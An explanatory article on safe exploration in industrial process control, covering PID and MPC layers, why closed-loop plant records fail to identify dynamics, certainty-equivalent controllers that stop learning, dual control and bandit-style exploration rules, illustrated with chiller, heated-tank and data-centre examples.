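# Safe Exploration in Industrial Process Control: Learning Plant Dynamics and Finding Better Setpoints

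## Setpoints, constraints and why a plant controller must sometimes experiment

Industrial process control keeps refineries, chemical reactors, distillation columns and large cooling systems running at chosen conditions. Safe exploration is the problem of how a controller can try unfamiliar operating conditions, and learn from them, without tripping equipment, spoiling product or hurting people. The problem exists because nobody knows exactly how a given plant will respond. Heat exchangers foul, sensors drift, and the cheapest way to run the plant today may be one its operators have never tried.

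### Variables and layers of control

A water-cooled chiller plant, the kind that cools a campus or a shopping centre, has most of the features that matter. Its chillers are large refrigeration machines that move heat from the water circulating through the buildings to a second loop, the condenser water. Cooling towers outside then release that heat to the air, mostly by evaporation, while fans drive air through them.

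Tower fan speed is a manipulated variable, which the controller can change directly. Condenser water temperature and refrigerant pressure are process variables, which are measured quantities that describe the plant's condition. Weather and the buildings' demand for cooling are disturbances, because they affect the plant but the controller cannot set them. A setpoint is the target value that a lower-level controller has to hold, such as 26 °C for condenser water.

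The lowest layer of control consists of local loops. Each one holds a process variable at its setpoint by moving a manipulated variable, usually with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or its two-term version, PI. If e is the setpoint minus the measurement, a PI controller sends the output

u = b + K·e + I

where b is a resting value and K a gain. At each control interval Δt the integral term I grows by (K/T)·e·Δt, with T a tuning time, so a small error that persists keeps pushing the output until the error has gone. The derivative term in full PID reacts to how fast the error is changing. The method is old. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, traces it to the 1920s and 1930s, when on-off controllers made plants oscillate and purely proportional ones left a steady offset; the first general-purpose three-term controller went on sale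 in 1939.

Such a loop does not test whether 26 °C is a good target; a supervisory layer chooses the target. At a chiller plant in Washington, D.C., studied in *Improved Cooling Tower Control of Legacy Chiller Plants* (Huang, Zuo and Sohn, 2017), local controllers vary the fan speeds to hold the condenser water at 29.44 °C, a setpoint specified by the level above them. By convention, this setpoint stays at its design value. Chemical plants often have more layers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a hierarchy in which real-time optimisation calculates the most economical setpoints, a supervisory controller steers the plant towards them, and PID loops carry out the moves within seconds. The optimiser typically has to wait for the plant to settle before it can recalculate. According to *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on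 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes it ineffective when disturbances come quickly.

An independent shutdown system stands apart from all of these. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated reactor and distillation column with every layer in place. It has eight PI loops that update once a minute, 22 alarms, and 11 interlocks, which are automatic protective actions that each monitor one variable. A supervisor, in this case a language model, may change setpoints within permitted ranges and start standby pumps. The supervisor may alter a loop's output, any active interlock overrides both the loop and the supervisor, and the valve then delivers whatever it physically can. An interlock that commands a vent to open fully therefore has no effect if the vent has lost its capacity.

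### Model predictive control and reinforcement learning

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a dynamic model, a set of equations for how the process variables move after each action. At every interval, it searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost that keeps the predictions within the constraints, which are limits on actions and process variables. It applies the first action, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Refineries and petrochemical plants had widely adopted MPC by the end of the 1980s. Other process industries have been slower to adopt it, and Skogestad cites the cost of obtaining and maintaining the model as a drawback.

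Reinforcement learning (RL) learns a policy, a rule that maps the plant's measured state to an action, from the rewards or penalties that follow the actions it tries. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) put an RL supervisor in charge of two working chiller plants. Its reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. Compared with the existing rule-based controllers, it cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The team preferred RL partly because MPC would have needed a detailed physical model of each building. The two methods overlap, since MPC can run on a learned model and some kinds of RL learn one. With either method, any knowledge of the plant that physics does not supply has to come from observing how the plant responds when someone changes something.

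### When the best setpoint is unknown

Some plants need very little experimentation. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, defines an active constraint as one that the plant should sit exactly on, in the present situation, to run at the lowest cost. For example, if an operator wants as much gas as possible from a well whose pressure must not fall below 170 bar, the best operating point is 170 bar. A pressure controller and a selector, a logic element that passes on the smaller of two valve commands, will hold the plant there without an optimiser or a search. Skogestad argues that academics overlooked such schemes for about 40 years because they believed the job required MPC, and the argument seems right for problems of this kind.

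Total power is lowest at an intermediate condenser-water setpoint, because colder water reduces the chillers' work but makes the tower fans run harder. The best setpoint depends on the load, the weather and the number of machines running, and no sensor shows directly when the plant has reached it. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the old controller kept this setpoint constant while the RL controller chose lower values on average, and lower values went with lower total power. The comparison uses a few points picked for similar weather and load, so it is better as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measurement of it. Huang and colleagues estimated from simulations with historical data that choosing the setpoint by MPC could save up to 9.67% of the annual energy used by chillers and towers.

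An invented plant makes the arithmetic easier to follow. All of its numbers are made up. Its condenser-water setpoint s is now 26 °C, and with load and weather held constant its total power is

P(s) = 400 + 2(s − 22)² kW.

Its chiller trips, meaning that it shuts itself down automatically, when a certain refrigerant pressure difference falls too low. The margin above that point is

m(s) = 20(s − 20) kPa.

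| Setpoint s (°C) | Power P (kW) | Margin before trip m (kPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (now) | 432 | 120 |
| 25 | 418 | 100 |
| 24 | 408 | 80 |
| 23 | 402 | 60 |
| 22 (cheapest) | 400 | 40 |
| 21 | 402 | 20 |
| 20 | 408 | 0 (trip) |

The controller has neither formula. Its meters at 26 °C give it one point on each curve and no slope, so it cannot determine whether raising or lowering the setpoint would save power, or how far away the trip is. Lowering the setpoint to 22 °C would save 32 kW, about 7% of the bill, but would also bring the plant closer to the trip. Each degree reduces the margin by the same 20 kPa, while the saving falls from 14 kW for the first degree to 2 kW for the last.

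The physics behind the example is real. *Condenser Water Temperature Control* (2014), an engineering bulletin from the chiller manufacturer Trane, describes a chiller model that relies on the refrigerant pressure difference to push oil through the compressor's rotors and bearings. This difference must be at least 158.6 kPa in normal operation. Colder condenser water saves chiller power but shrinks the difference. According to the bulletin, the minimum difference is seldom the most efficient point for the whole system because of the extra fan and pump energy, so the example puts the optimum at 22 °C rather than right at the 20 °C trip. The real protection is less abrupt than the invented one because it adds up the shortfall below 158.6 kPa over time and trips when the total grows too large, with an absolute floor of about 53 kPa.

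### What exploration is for

Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn about the plant, while exploitation means choosing the action that looks best given current knowledge. People explore plants for three purposes, which call for different actions.

One reason to experiment is to learn the dynamics, meaning how fast, how far and by what path the process variables respond. The controller learns these from the transient that follows a change. When Vyas and Mercangöz stepped the setpoints of their eight simulated loops, the responses took between 8 and 33 minutes to settle and overshot their targets by up to 20%. In the invented plant, a 20% overshoot on a step from 26 to 22 °C would briefly take the water to 21.2 °C, where the margin is 24 kPa instead of 40, a drop that the steady-state table doesn't show.

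A controller may also experiment to find a better steady setpoint. It holds 25 °C until the plant has settled, then compares the power with what it was at 26 °C. Readings taken during the transient would distort this comparison. In *Safe Optimization of an Industrial Refrigeration Process*, Korkmaz, Zagórowska and Mercangöz (2022) simulated compressors that took about 200 seconds to reach a new steady state. Their optimiser acted only every 250 seconds and learned the compressors' unknown power curves from the settled readings.

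The remaining purpose is to widen data coverage, the range of states and actions in the training data. A night at 24 °C in mild weather may bring no worthwhile savings but still give a model its only examples of that combination. Luo and colleagues trained models on months of records from a controller that had repeated many of the same actions, and the models' predictions often did not depend on the actions at all.

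A single move can partly serve all three purposes. A step to 25 °C, held for an hour, produces a transient, a steady power reading and a new combination of conditions. But if a signal switches quickly to reveal the dynamics, the power never settles, and a slow search near the present optimum leaves most of the operating range untested.

### Limits on actions, limits on process variables and hard trips

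A controller can guarantee that its own actions stay within limits without any knowledge of the plant. If a chiller's temperature setpoint must stay between 40 and 52 °F, the software discards any value outside that range before sending it. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints of this type. Even these caused trouble, because some combinations left no permitted action and the system then had to hand control back to the old controller.

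Limits on process variables are harder. The same team had 24 of them, for example that a certain water temperature should stay at or below 45 °F over the coming minutes. Whether an action respects such a limit depends on the plant and the weather, so the controller must predict, and the limit holds only as well as the prediction does. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the difference into the mathematics. The action u must belong to an allowed set, full stop. The state x need only satisfy

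Pr[x ∈ X] ≥ 1 − δ

where X is the set of acceptable states and δ the probability of violation that the operator will tolerate.

The prediction is still necessary when actions are tightly limited. Vyas and Mercangöz state that the permitted setpoint ranges in their plant do not guarantee a safe trajectory, and Trane's manual *Chiller System Design and Control* gives an everyday example. An office building stands empty over a cool autumn weekend, and the tower water falls to 4.4 °C. On a warm Monday, somebody starts a chiller, which is an ordinary permitted action. The cold water keeps the refrigerant pressure difference from building up in time, so the chiller shuts off. Measurement error has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues found two water thermometers that should have agreed but differed by 2 °F (1.1 °C). An error of that size in the invented plant's condenser-water reading would hide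 22 kPa of margin, more than half of what is left at 22 °C.

Hard trips are thresholds at which protective equipment acts regardless of what the controller has requested. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a version of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard test problem in chemical engineering, that halts when reactor pressure passes 3,000 kPa or reactor temperature passes 175 °C. Trips commonly latch, meaning they stay in force after the cause has gone. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the reactor heating cuts out at 348 K and stays off until the temperature has dropped below 345 K and someone has requested a reset. Six of their 11 interlocks stop the whole plant.

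A controller can correct its mistake after exceeding a predicted limit, but not after causing a trip, which shuts the plant down. In one run, Korkmaz and colleagues' optimiser jumped to a high cooling load it had never explored and exceeded its cap on total power. It then used the new readings to back off. Had the cap been a trip, the plant would have shut down before the optimiser could do so.

### The price of a failed experiment

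The mildest harm is lost or spoiled output. A distillation column makes product of the wrong purity until it returns to its proper temperatures, and a refrigeration plant under test may fail to deliver the cooling its users need. Equipment wear is the next most serious harm. Luo and colleagues' controller could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours, to prevent frequent cycling. According to Trane, unstable control of condenser water can cause problems ranging from nuisance trips and one-hour lockouts to compressor failure. Stopping a chemical plant costs more. In Vyas and Mercangöz's benchmark, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when no supervisor intervened, with a combined loss of $399,000 at their assumed prices.

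Restarting a plant after a stop is itself dangerous. The *Safety Digest* of the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. The estimate rests on loss data from the early 1990s, so the multiple may have changed, but a 2010 study of refineries also found that half of all incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. At a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001, a failed startup sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted material into a catch tank. When workers tried to open the tank twelve hours later, the cover blew off and three of them died. In 2008 a vessel at a pesticide plant in West Virginia exploded and killed two people during a restart after a control-system upgrade. Exploratory control caused neither accident,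 but every unnecessary trip it causes adds a restart.

None of this applies in a simulator. A plant stop in Vyas and Mercangöz's benchmark ends the episode, and the next one can begin. Before Alhazmi's software accepts most kinds of action, it copies the exact state of the simulated plant, simulates six hours with the action and six hours without it, and compares the two. RL was developed in settings like these, where a learner can fail thousands of times before it finds a good policy. On a physical plant, the learner must respect the limits during training as well as afterward. Bloor and colleagues reserve the term "safe RL" for methods that enforce safety during learning.

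A real plant also cannot run faster than real time. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their chiller plants, and each site produced about 300 data points a day. The facility managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

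## Why records of normal operation teach a model too little

Most plants already store years of measurements, and a controller that could learn from them would not need to experiment. Nearly all of these records are closed-loop data, meaning a feedback controller was adjusting the inputs while sensors recorded the outputs. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) describes this as the normal situation in production plants and heating systems. A good controller keeps the plant nearly steady, so even long records contain little variation to learn from. The variation that remains in the inputs is mostly the controller's reaction to the process variables, which makes it hard to separate the inputs' effects from what the plant would have done anyway.

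### What feedback hides

A heated tank is enough to show the problem. Let x be the deviation of its temperature from the setpoint in °C, u the change in heater output from its usual level, and x⁺ the deviation one step later:

x⁺ = ax + bu

The number a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step if nobody touches the heater, and b is the effect of the heater. A proportional controller sets u = −kx, so

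x⁺ = ax − bkx = (a − bk)x

The log alone gives the ratio of each deviation to the one before it, which equals a − bk. Since the gain k is known, this leaves one equation with two unknowns, a and b. If k = 0.4 and the ratio is 0.7, every pair on the line a = 0.7 + 0.4b fits equally well. That includes a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and a = 0.8, b = 0.25, but also a = 0.7, b = 0, a heater that does nothing, and a = 0.6, b = −0.25, a heater that cools the tank. Ten more years of the same records would not narrow the choice. Random disturbances do not help either, because the controller responds to the disturbed temperature by the same rule.

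The difference between the pairs matters as soon as someone changes the controller. Suppose the real tank has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, but an engineer has fitted the other pair.

| Gain k | Real tank, 0.9 − 0.5k | Fitted model, 0.8 − 0.25k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 (in the logs) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3.2 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −1.10 | −0.20 |

At k = 3.2 the model predicts that any deviation will vanish in one step, but in the real tank the deviation changes sign and shrinks only to 70% of its previous size. At k = 4 the model still predicts quick settling, but the real temperature swings grow by 10% a step until something trips. The model is also a poor guide to setpoints. If the operator raises the heater by one unit and leaves it there, the temperature settles b/(1 − a) higher, which is 5 °C in the real tank and 1.25 °C in the model.

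Several kinds of extra information can determine both a and b. If the tank also runs for a while at k = 1, the log gives a − b = 0.4 as well as a − 0.4b = 0.7, and the only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Setpoint changes also work, because they adjust the heater for reasons unrelated to the current temperature. An engineer who knows from the heater's rating that b = 0.5 can calculate a = 0.9 from a − 0.4b = 0.7. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) proves more generally that, when the effect of the inputs is already known, the records can determine the best linear controller provided that the states, taken together, have varied in every direction and the plant can be stabilised.

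A more complicated controller can also make a plant identifiable, meaning that the data could, in principle, single out one set of parameters. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, worked out exactly when this is true under fixed linear feedback with no outside signal. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which concerns electrical loads, reports that constant feedback makes identification impossible, while feedback of sufficiently high order, in effect a controller with enough memory of the past, can make it possible. The integral term of a PI controller provides such memory, so real logs are seldom as uninformative as the tank's. However, a parameter that the data determine in principle can still have an enormous error in practice.

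### Persistent excitation and the least-explored direction

Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Put each step's pair (x, u) in a row of a matrix X and the next deviations in a column y. The estimate of (a, b) is then (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. If the unpredictable part of each step has variance σ² and is independent from step to step, the covariance of the estimate in a long record is approximately

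σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

The matrix XᵀX measures how much the data varied in each direction of the (x, u) plane. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the total squared variation along one of them. The error variance of the estimate in that direction is σ²/λ. The least certain combination of parameters therefore has variance σ²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, and no amount of data along the other eigenvectors reduces it.

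For the tank under u = −0.4x, every row is a multiple of (1, −0.4). If S is the sum of all the x², the eigenvalues are 1.16S and 0. The direction with eigenvalue zero is (0.4, 1), so raising b by 1 and a by 0.4 leaves every prediction unchanged. This direction runs along the same line of indistinguishable pairs as before. A longer log increases S, but the other eigenvalue stays at zero.

Persistent excitation rules this out. The data are persistently exciting if, for some window length N and some number α > 0, λ_min calculated over any N consecutive steps is at least α. New information then keeps arriving in every direction, and the error in every parameter shrinks as the record grows. The condition must hold for x and u jointly. A heater signal can look random and still be useless if it is always −0.4 times the temperature. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (DTU Compute, 2024), a set of lecture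 slides, notes that a closed-loop experiment can be uninformative when the controller is too simple, even if the input by itself is persistently exciting.

Adding a small independent test signal to the controller's output makes it possible to estimate b from the tank's data. If the signal has standard deviation s, the variance of the estimate after N steps is approximately σ²/(Ns²), however much the temperature varied. With σ = 0.1 °C, s = 0.05 heater units and 100 steps, the standard error is 0.2, which is large for a true value of 0.5. A signal ten times larger reduces the standard error to 0.02. The smaller signal would take 10,000 steps to reach the same precision.

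Persistent excitation is enough for a linear model, whose parameters are the same at every operating point. Real plants are nonlinear, so the data must also cover the range in which the controller will use the model. Small, rich variations around 60 °C can determine the tank's behaviour there very precisely but give no evidence about 80 °C, where heat losses are different. Plant historians, the databases that store operating records, may happen to contain useful stretches, such as startups and changes of grade. *Machine Learning Techniques for Model Identification from Historical Data for Control* (2018) accepts that some intervals are informative enough, but reports that industry generally uses its archives to assess performance and detect faults rather than to fit control models. It attributes this partly to correlated inputs and disturbances with long-lasting effects.

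### How a certainty-equivalent controller stops learning

A controller that keeps refitting its model will not necessarily correct it. The simplest such controller uses certainty equivalence. It fits a model to the data so far, calculates the best action as if the model were exactly true, applies it, and refits.

Suppose the tank's controller minimises the average of x² + u², and its current model is the false pair a = 0.8, b = 0.25. The best gain for that model is 0.40 after rounding. When the controller applies this gain, deviations in the real tank shrink to 0.7 of their size at each step and the average of x² + u² is 2.27σ². Both results match the model's predictions, so no error appears that could correct the model. The best gain for the real tank is 0.62, which would give an average of 2.12σ², so the controller's average stays about 7% too high.

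In *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Campi and Kumar (1998) cite an earlier proof that least squares can converge to the wrong plant with positive probability, even when the true plant is one of a finite list of candidates. The records contain some independent variation while the controller's gain is changing, but this variation dies away as the gain settles. Its total over all time may be finite, so noise in the early data can leave a permanent error. Campi and Kumar show that this error lies entirely in the "unexcited subspace", the directions in which total variation stays finite.

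A false model that survives can also be too pessimistic about what the plant could achieve, but never too optimistic. It must predict the plant's actual cost under the controller designed from it, and no controller can do better than the true optimum. To counter this pessimism, Campi and Kumar add a small term to the least-squares criterion that favours models with a low predicted cost. The term grows without limit, but more slowly than the logarithm of time, so it does not overwhelm the data. They prove that the resulting controller reaches the optimal long-run cost if the true parameters lie in a known bounded set.

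In *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* (1986), Polderman proved that a model with the wrong parameters, even if it agrees with the closed-loop data, does not give the optimal control law except in special cases. The proof applies to noise-free linear plants with fully measured states and a quadratic cost.

The result depends on what the controller minimises. *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain* (Liu, 2026) studies a regulator that tries only to keep the output on its setpoint, with no penalty for moving the input. For the tank its gain would be a/b = 1.8. Halving both parameters gives the same gain, so an error in their common scale does no harm while the setpoint stays at zero. Liu proves that least squares still finds the true values without any test signal, provided there are at least two parameters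 and some technical conditions hold. But the squared error in the common scale falls only roughly as 1/log n, so going from a thousand samples to a million about halves it. The ratios that determine the feedback improve far faster, roughly as 1/n. With a single parameter the regulator may never learn, because a zero setpoint makes it send zero input for ever.

Acting on the fitted model works well once the model is accurate. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that the performance loss grows with the square of the parameter error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) recounts that later certainty-equivalent methods inject an exploratory signal because the weakness is in how the data are generated.

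### Three models on a Google server floor

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) at Google tested these ideas on a working data centre. They controlled dozens of air handling units, which blow hot server air past pipes of chilled water and return it to the cold aisles between the racks. Each unit had two manipulated variables, its fan speed and its water valve. They aimed to hold cold-aisle temperature and air pressure at their setpoints with as little fan power and water as possible. Server load and the temperature of the entering water were disturbances.

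The model was linear, with a time step of 30 seconds:

x[t] = Σ Aₖx[t−k] + Σ Bₖu[t−k] + C·d[t−1]

Here x is the measured temperatures and pressures, u is the fan and valve commands, and d is the disturbances. The index k runs from 1 to 5, so the model used the previous two and a half minutes of data. The team assumed that each sensor responds directly only to nearby units, and they used the same parameters for parts of the floor with the same layout. Both choices reduced the amount of data they needed. An MPC controller then optimised about 1,200 planned fan and valve settings every 30 seconds.

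To collect data, the team let each fan and valve follow its own random walk:

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v))

with v drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ. The range from u_min to u_max came from historical operation, and the limit Δ on each move protected the hardware from abrupt changes. These limits applied only to the actions. The walk did not depend on temperature, so it broke the tie between inputs and states. Once MPC took over, the team updated the model only with readings that it had predicted badly, by more than two standard deviations, so that long quiet periods would not swamp the informative data.

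They compared three versions of the model:

- The exploration model learned from 3 hours of the random walk.
- The log model learned from a week of records under the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data.
- The certainty-equivalent model learned from 3 hours in which the controller always applied the action that looked best, within the same safe range.

The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the entering water temperature. A model can reproduce these records by learning the offset without learning what the valve does. Luo and colleagues found the same fault in their chiller models.

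Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. Because the team could not repeat the same weather and server load for each model, they kept only readings from times and units where temperature was within 0.25 °C of its setpoint and pressure was similarly close. They then sorted these readings by disturbance. The costs below are in the units of the controller's quadratic objective.

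| Entering water | Server load (share of maximum) | Exploration | PID logs | Certainty-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20.5 °C | up to 0.7 | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| above 20.5 °C | up to 0.7 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| up to 20.5 °C | above 0.7 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| above 20.5 °C | above 0.7 | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All | All | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

Exploration gave the lowest cost in every row. Overall, the cost was 6.5% lower than with the PID logs and 21.5% lower than with certainty equivalence. The controller that had never explored kept temperatures and pressures near their targets but used much more fan power and water, as one would expect from a model that had settled too early.

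The water was warmer on the day of the certainty-equivalent test, and a referee asked whether this made the comparison unfair, in a review that NIPS (2018) published with the paper. By a rough calculation from the table, the certainty-equivalent average would have been about 137 instead of 140.4 if the four conditions had occurred in the same proportions as on the exploration model's day. Warmer water therefore explains little of the gap, at least as measured by these broad bands.

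Exploration's advantage over the PID logs is less certain. Before the team removed off-target readings, the averages were 115.9 for exploration, 116.6 for the logs and 139.9 for certainty equivalence, so exploration and the logs differed by less than 1%. The filter discarded 23% of the log model's readings and 14% of the exploration model's. Filtering makes the comparison fairer, since letting the aisles drift can save power, but much of the measured benefit depends on it. One day per controller on one floor is also too short to average out conditions that the team did not measure. The result supports 3 hours of exploration as a good substitute for a week of logs, but it does not establish a 6.5% saving, and the log model did run a real server floor for a day.

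In a separate test, MPC using the exploration model regulated the same variables as the old PID controllers for a day, and the team compared the results with a week of PID control. The average cost was 116.7 with MPC and 142.2 with the PID controllers, although the PID controllers had the lower cost when water temperature and load were both low. After converting the costs to money, the team estimated that MPC could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs if it controlled the cold aisles directly.

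### Models that fit the logs and fail in control

Two studies from 2026 make the comparison in simulated houses, where every controller can be given the same weather. *BuilDyn* (Koch, Krug and colleagues, 2026) simulated one house for a year and counted the combinations of indoor temperature and heating power that occurred. PI and on-off thermostat control produced only a narrow band of combinations. Deliberately varying the heating covered much more of the range that an RL agent visited while learning.

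Koch and colleagues then trained one neural network on a year of PI control at 22 °C and another of the same type on a year of heating that ramped up and down. They started the house at various temperatures, applied heating levels from zero to full power, and checked whether each network predicted the right direction of temperature change over the next 15 minutes. The PI-trained network was right 76% of the time and the ramp-trained one 96%. A network trained on many normally controlled houses was right only 54% of the time, so more variety in the buildings did not make up for the lack of variety in the heating.

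Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, then measured how such errors affect control. They trained networks of three designs on data from 64 simulated houses, under either routine operation or one of three kinds of deliberately varied heating, and used each network for MPC in 32 houses outside its training data. They evaluated control by a combined measure of discomfort and heating use over one month.

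| Model | Error on routine data (K) | Error under MPC (K) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, routine data | 0.03–0.08 | 1.1–3.6 | 4,597–81,198 |
| Networks, varied heating | 0.14–0.34 | 0.14–0.36 | 607–737 |
| Linear model, refitted daily | 0.10 | 0.66 | 649 |
| PI controller, no model | – | – | 964 |

The usual way to choose a model is to test it on records held back from training. Here, that test would have selected a network with an error of 0.033 K, but its cost under MPC was 15,703, sixteen times that of a plain PI controller. MPC searches for actions with low predicted cost, so it exploits model errors that make the predicted cost too low. With the worst network, MPC used about half as much heating as with the good ones and left the houses far outside their comfort range.

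These results come from simulations with perfect weather forecasts and single-zone houses, so the size of the gap may not carry over to an industrial plant. The linear model is also an important exception. It began with only 12 days of routine records from the house it was to control and came within 7% of the best network. Raisch and colleagues credit linear models with extrapolating well. Daily refitting probably helped too, since the switch from the old controller to MPC supplied variation that is missing under a fixed controller. But the linear model's remaining errors became serious when the controller made larger moves. When the penalty on discomfort was a hundred times larger, the linear model's costs exceeded 10 million in a quarter of the houses, while the upper quartile for the best network was 5,502. Raisch and colleagues attribute this to oscillations, which inaccurate predictions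 and larger control moves can together cause.

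## Deciding how much to explore

Lazic and colleagues varied fan and valve settings at random for three hours and got a model at least as useful as one built from a week of ordinary records. Their experiment did not establish how long such variation should last or how large it should be. A test uses extra energy or loses product while it runs, and it may cause an automatic shutdown. The benefit comes later, through better decisions, and only if conditions stay similar long enough for the controller to use what it has learned.

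### Actions that change what the controller knows

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this trade-off in 1960 under the name dual control. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, explain his idea of a "dual effect": an action steers the plant, and it can also change how much the controller will know afterwards. An ideal controller would weigh both. Let I stand for everything it knows now, meaning its latest measurements and a probability distribution over the plant's unknown parameters. The lowest expected cost with n steps remaining is then

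Vₙ(I) = min over u of E[cost of this step + Vₙ₋₁(I⁺)]

where I⁺ is what the controller will know after it has applied u and read the sensors. Because I⁺ depends on u, an action that costs more now can still win if it leads to cheaper actions later. The equation contains no separate reward for exploring. Information counts only as far as it improves later decisions.

Almost nobody can solve this equation for a real plant. The heated tank from the previous section has only two unknown parameters, a and b. Even if the controller's belief about them stays Gaussian, describing it takes five numbers (two means, two variances and a covariance), and the temperature is a sixth. A table with 100 values of each would have 10¹² entries, and for every entry the computer would have to average over the possible next readings for each candidate action. With ten unknown parameters, a Gaussian belief alone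 takes 65 numbers.

Certainty equivalence avoids the difficulty by treating the current estimate as exact, so the controller cannot respond to uncertainty in its estimates. Simpkins, de Callafon and Todorov point out in *Optimal trade-off between exploration and exploitation* that a controller can balance exploration and exploitation within one cost function only if it responds to that uncertainty.

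### Caution and probing

Bar-Shalom and Tse studied a problem small enough to settle by brute-force simulation. It lasts two steps, starts at x = 0 and follows

x⁺ = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + noise

The cost is half the sum of x² and ru² over both steps, where r is the price of using the input. The controller does not know b. At the last step there is no future left to learn for, and the best input is

u = −b̂(0.7x + 3.5)/(r + b̂² + s²)

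where b̂ is the current estimate of b and s² its variance. Certainty equivalence leaves out s², so it uses a larger input. The smaller input is what control theorists call caution: a large input multiplied by an uncertain gain has a very uncertain result. Probing usually pulls the other way. A larger first input makes the effect of b stand out from the noise, so the controller can choose its second input better.

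In one case, b̂ was −0.5, s² was 0.5 and r was 1. Certainty equivalence gave a first input of 2.53, with an average cost of 18.16. Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximate dual controller gave 1.33, with an average cost of 17.35. They also averaged 10,000 simulated runs for each candidate input and found that the best was 1.63, with an average cost of 17.23. Caution therefore mattered more than probing in this case.

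Another case had b̂ = 0 and r = 0.2, so the controller had no information about whether its input would raise or lower x. Certainty equivalence and the purely cautious rule both gave a first input of zero. A zero input provides no information about b, so the second input was also zero, and the average cost was 24.10. The best first input, 1.67, lowered the average cost to 17.60 and cut the standard deviation of b from 0.71 to about 0.25 before the second decision. The chiller plant's controller starts in much the same position, with one power reading at 26 °C and no information about the slope.

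In the other six cases, a cautious rule that never probed on purpose came within 5% of the best cost. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon and to "accidental learning", since an input applied for control also reveals something about b. Deliberate probing should be worth more in a plant that will run for thousands more steps than in a two-step problem, because the controller can use the knowledge at every later step.

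### Rules for choosing the next action

Practical controllers use simpler rules. Several of them come from the study of multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options whose average payoffs it does not know. Suppose the controller of the invented chiller plant has these beliefs about three setpoints:

| Setpoint (°C) | Expected power (kW) | Standard deviation (kW) |
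|---|---|---|
| 25 | 418 | 2 |
| 24 | 412 | 10 |
| 21 | 415 | 25 |

Pure exploitation means choosing 24 °C. The simplest way to add exploration is the ε-greedy rule, which chooses a random option with some small probability ε and the best-looking option otherwise.

Optimism under uncertainty means judging each option by the best result that is still plausible. Subtracting two standard deviations from the three powers gives 414, 392 and 365 kW, so the controller tries 21 °C. If the result is worse than hoped, the uncertainty there shrinks and the controller tries another setpoint.

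In Thompson sampling, the controller draws one random value from each setpoint's distribution and uses the setpoint with the lowest value. It would pick 21 °C about four times in ten. It rarely tries setpoints that are probably bad, and nobody has to set an exploration rate.

A designer can also add an explicit information term to the objective, for example by minimising expected power minus w times the standard deviation. The choice then switches from 24 to 21 °C as w passes 0.2. Korkmaz and colleagues' refrigeration optimiser has such an adjustable weight. *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) lists other measures of information, including the predicted covariance of the estimates and Fisher information, which describes how precisely the expected readings would determine the parameters.

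When actions vary continuously, as fan speeds do, the controller can simply add a small random number to the input that looks best.

None of these rules accounts for the risk of a trip. The plant has never run at 21 °C, so the controller's estimates of both power and pressure margin are uncertain there, and the actual margin is only 20 kPa. Optimistic estimates of power therefore steer the controller towards the setpoint where an error is most likely to cause a trip. A plant needs a separate safety check to decide which setpoints the rule may choose from.

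### Regret and the case for added noise

Theorists compare such rules by their regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start:

Regret(T) = (total cost over T steps) − T·J*

where J* is the lowest achievable average cost. If the chiller plant stays at 26 °C, its regret grows by 32 kWh every hour for ever. If its controller finds 22 °C and stays there, the regret stops growing.

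Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, settled how slowly regret can grow for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic and the controller measures the full state. With d_x state variables and d_u inputs, the best possible growth rate is

√(d_u² · d_x · T)

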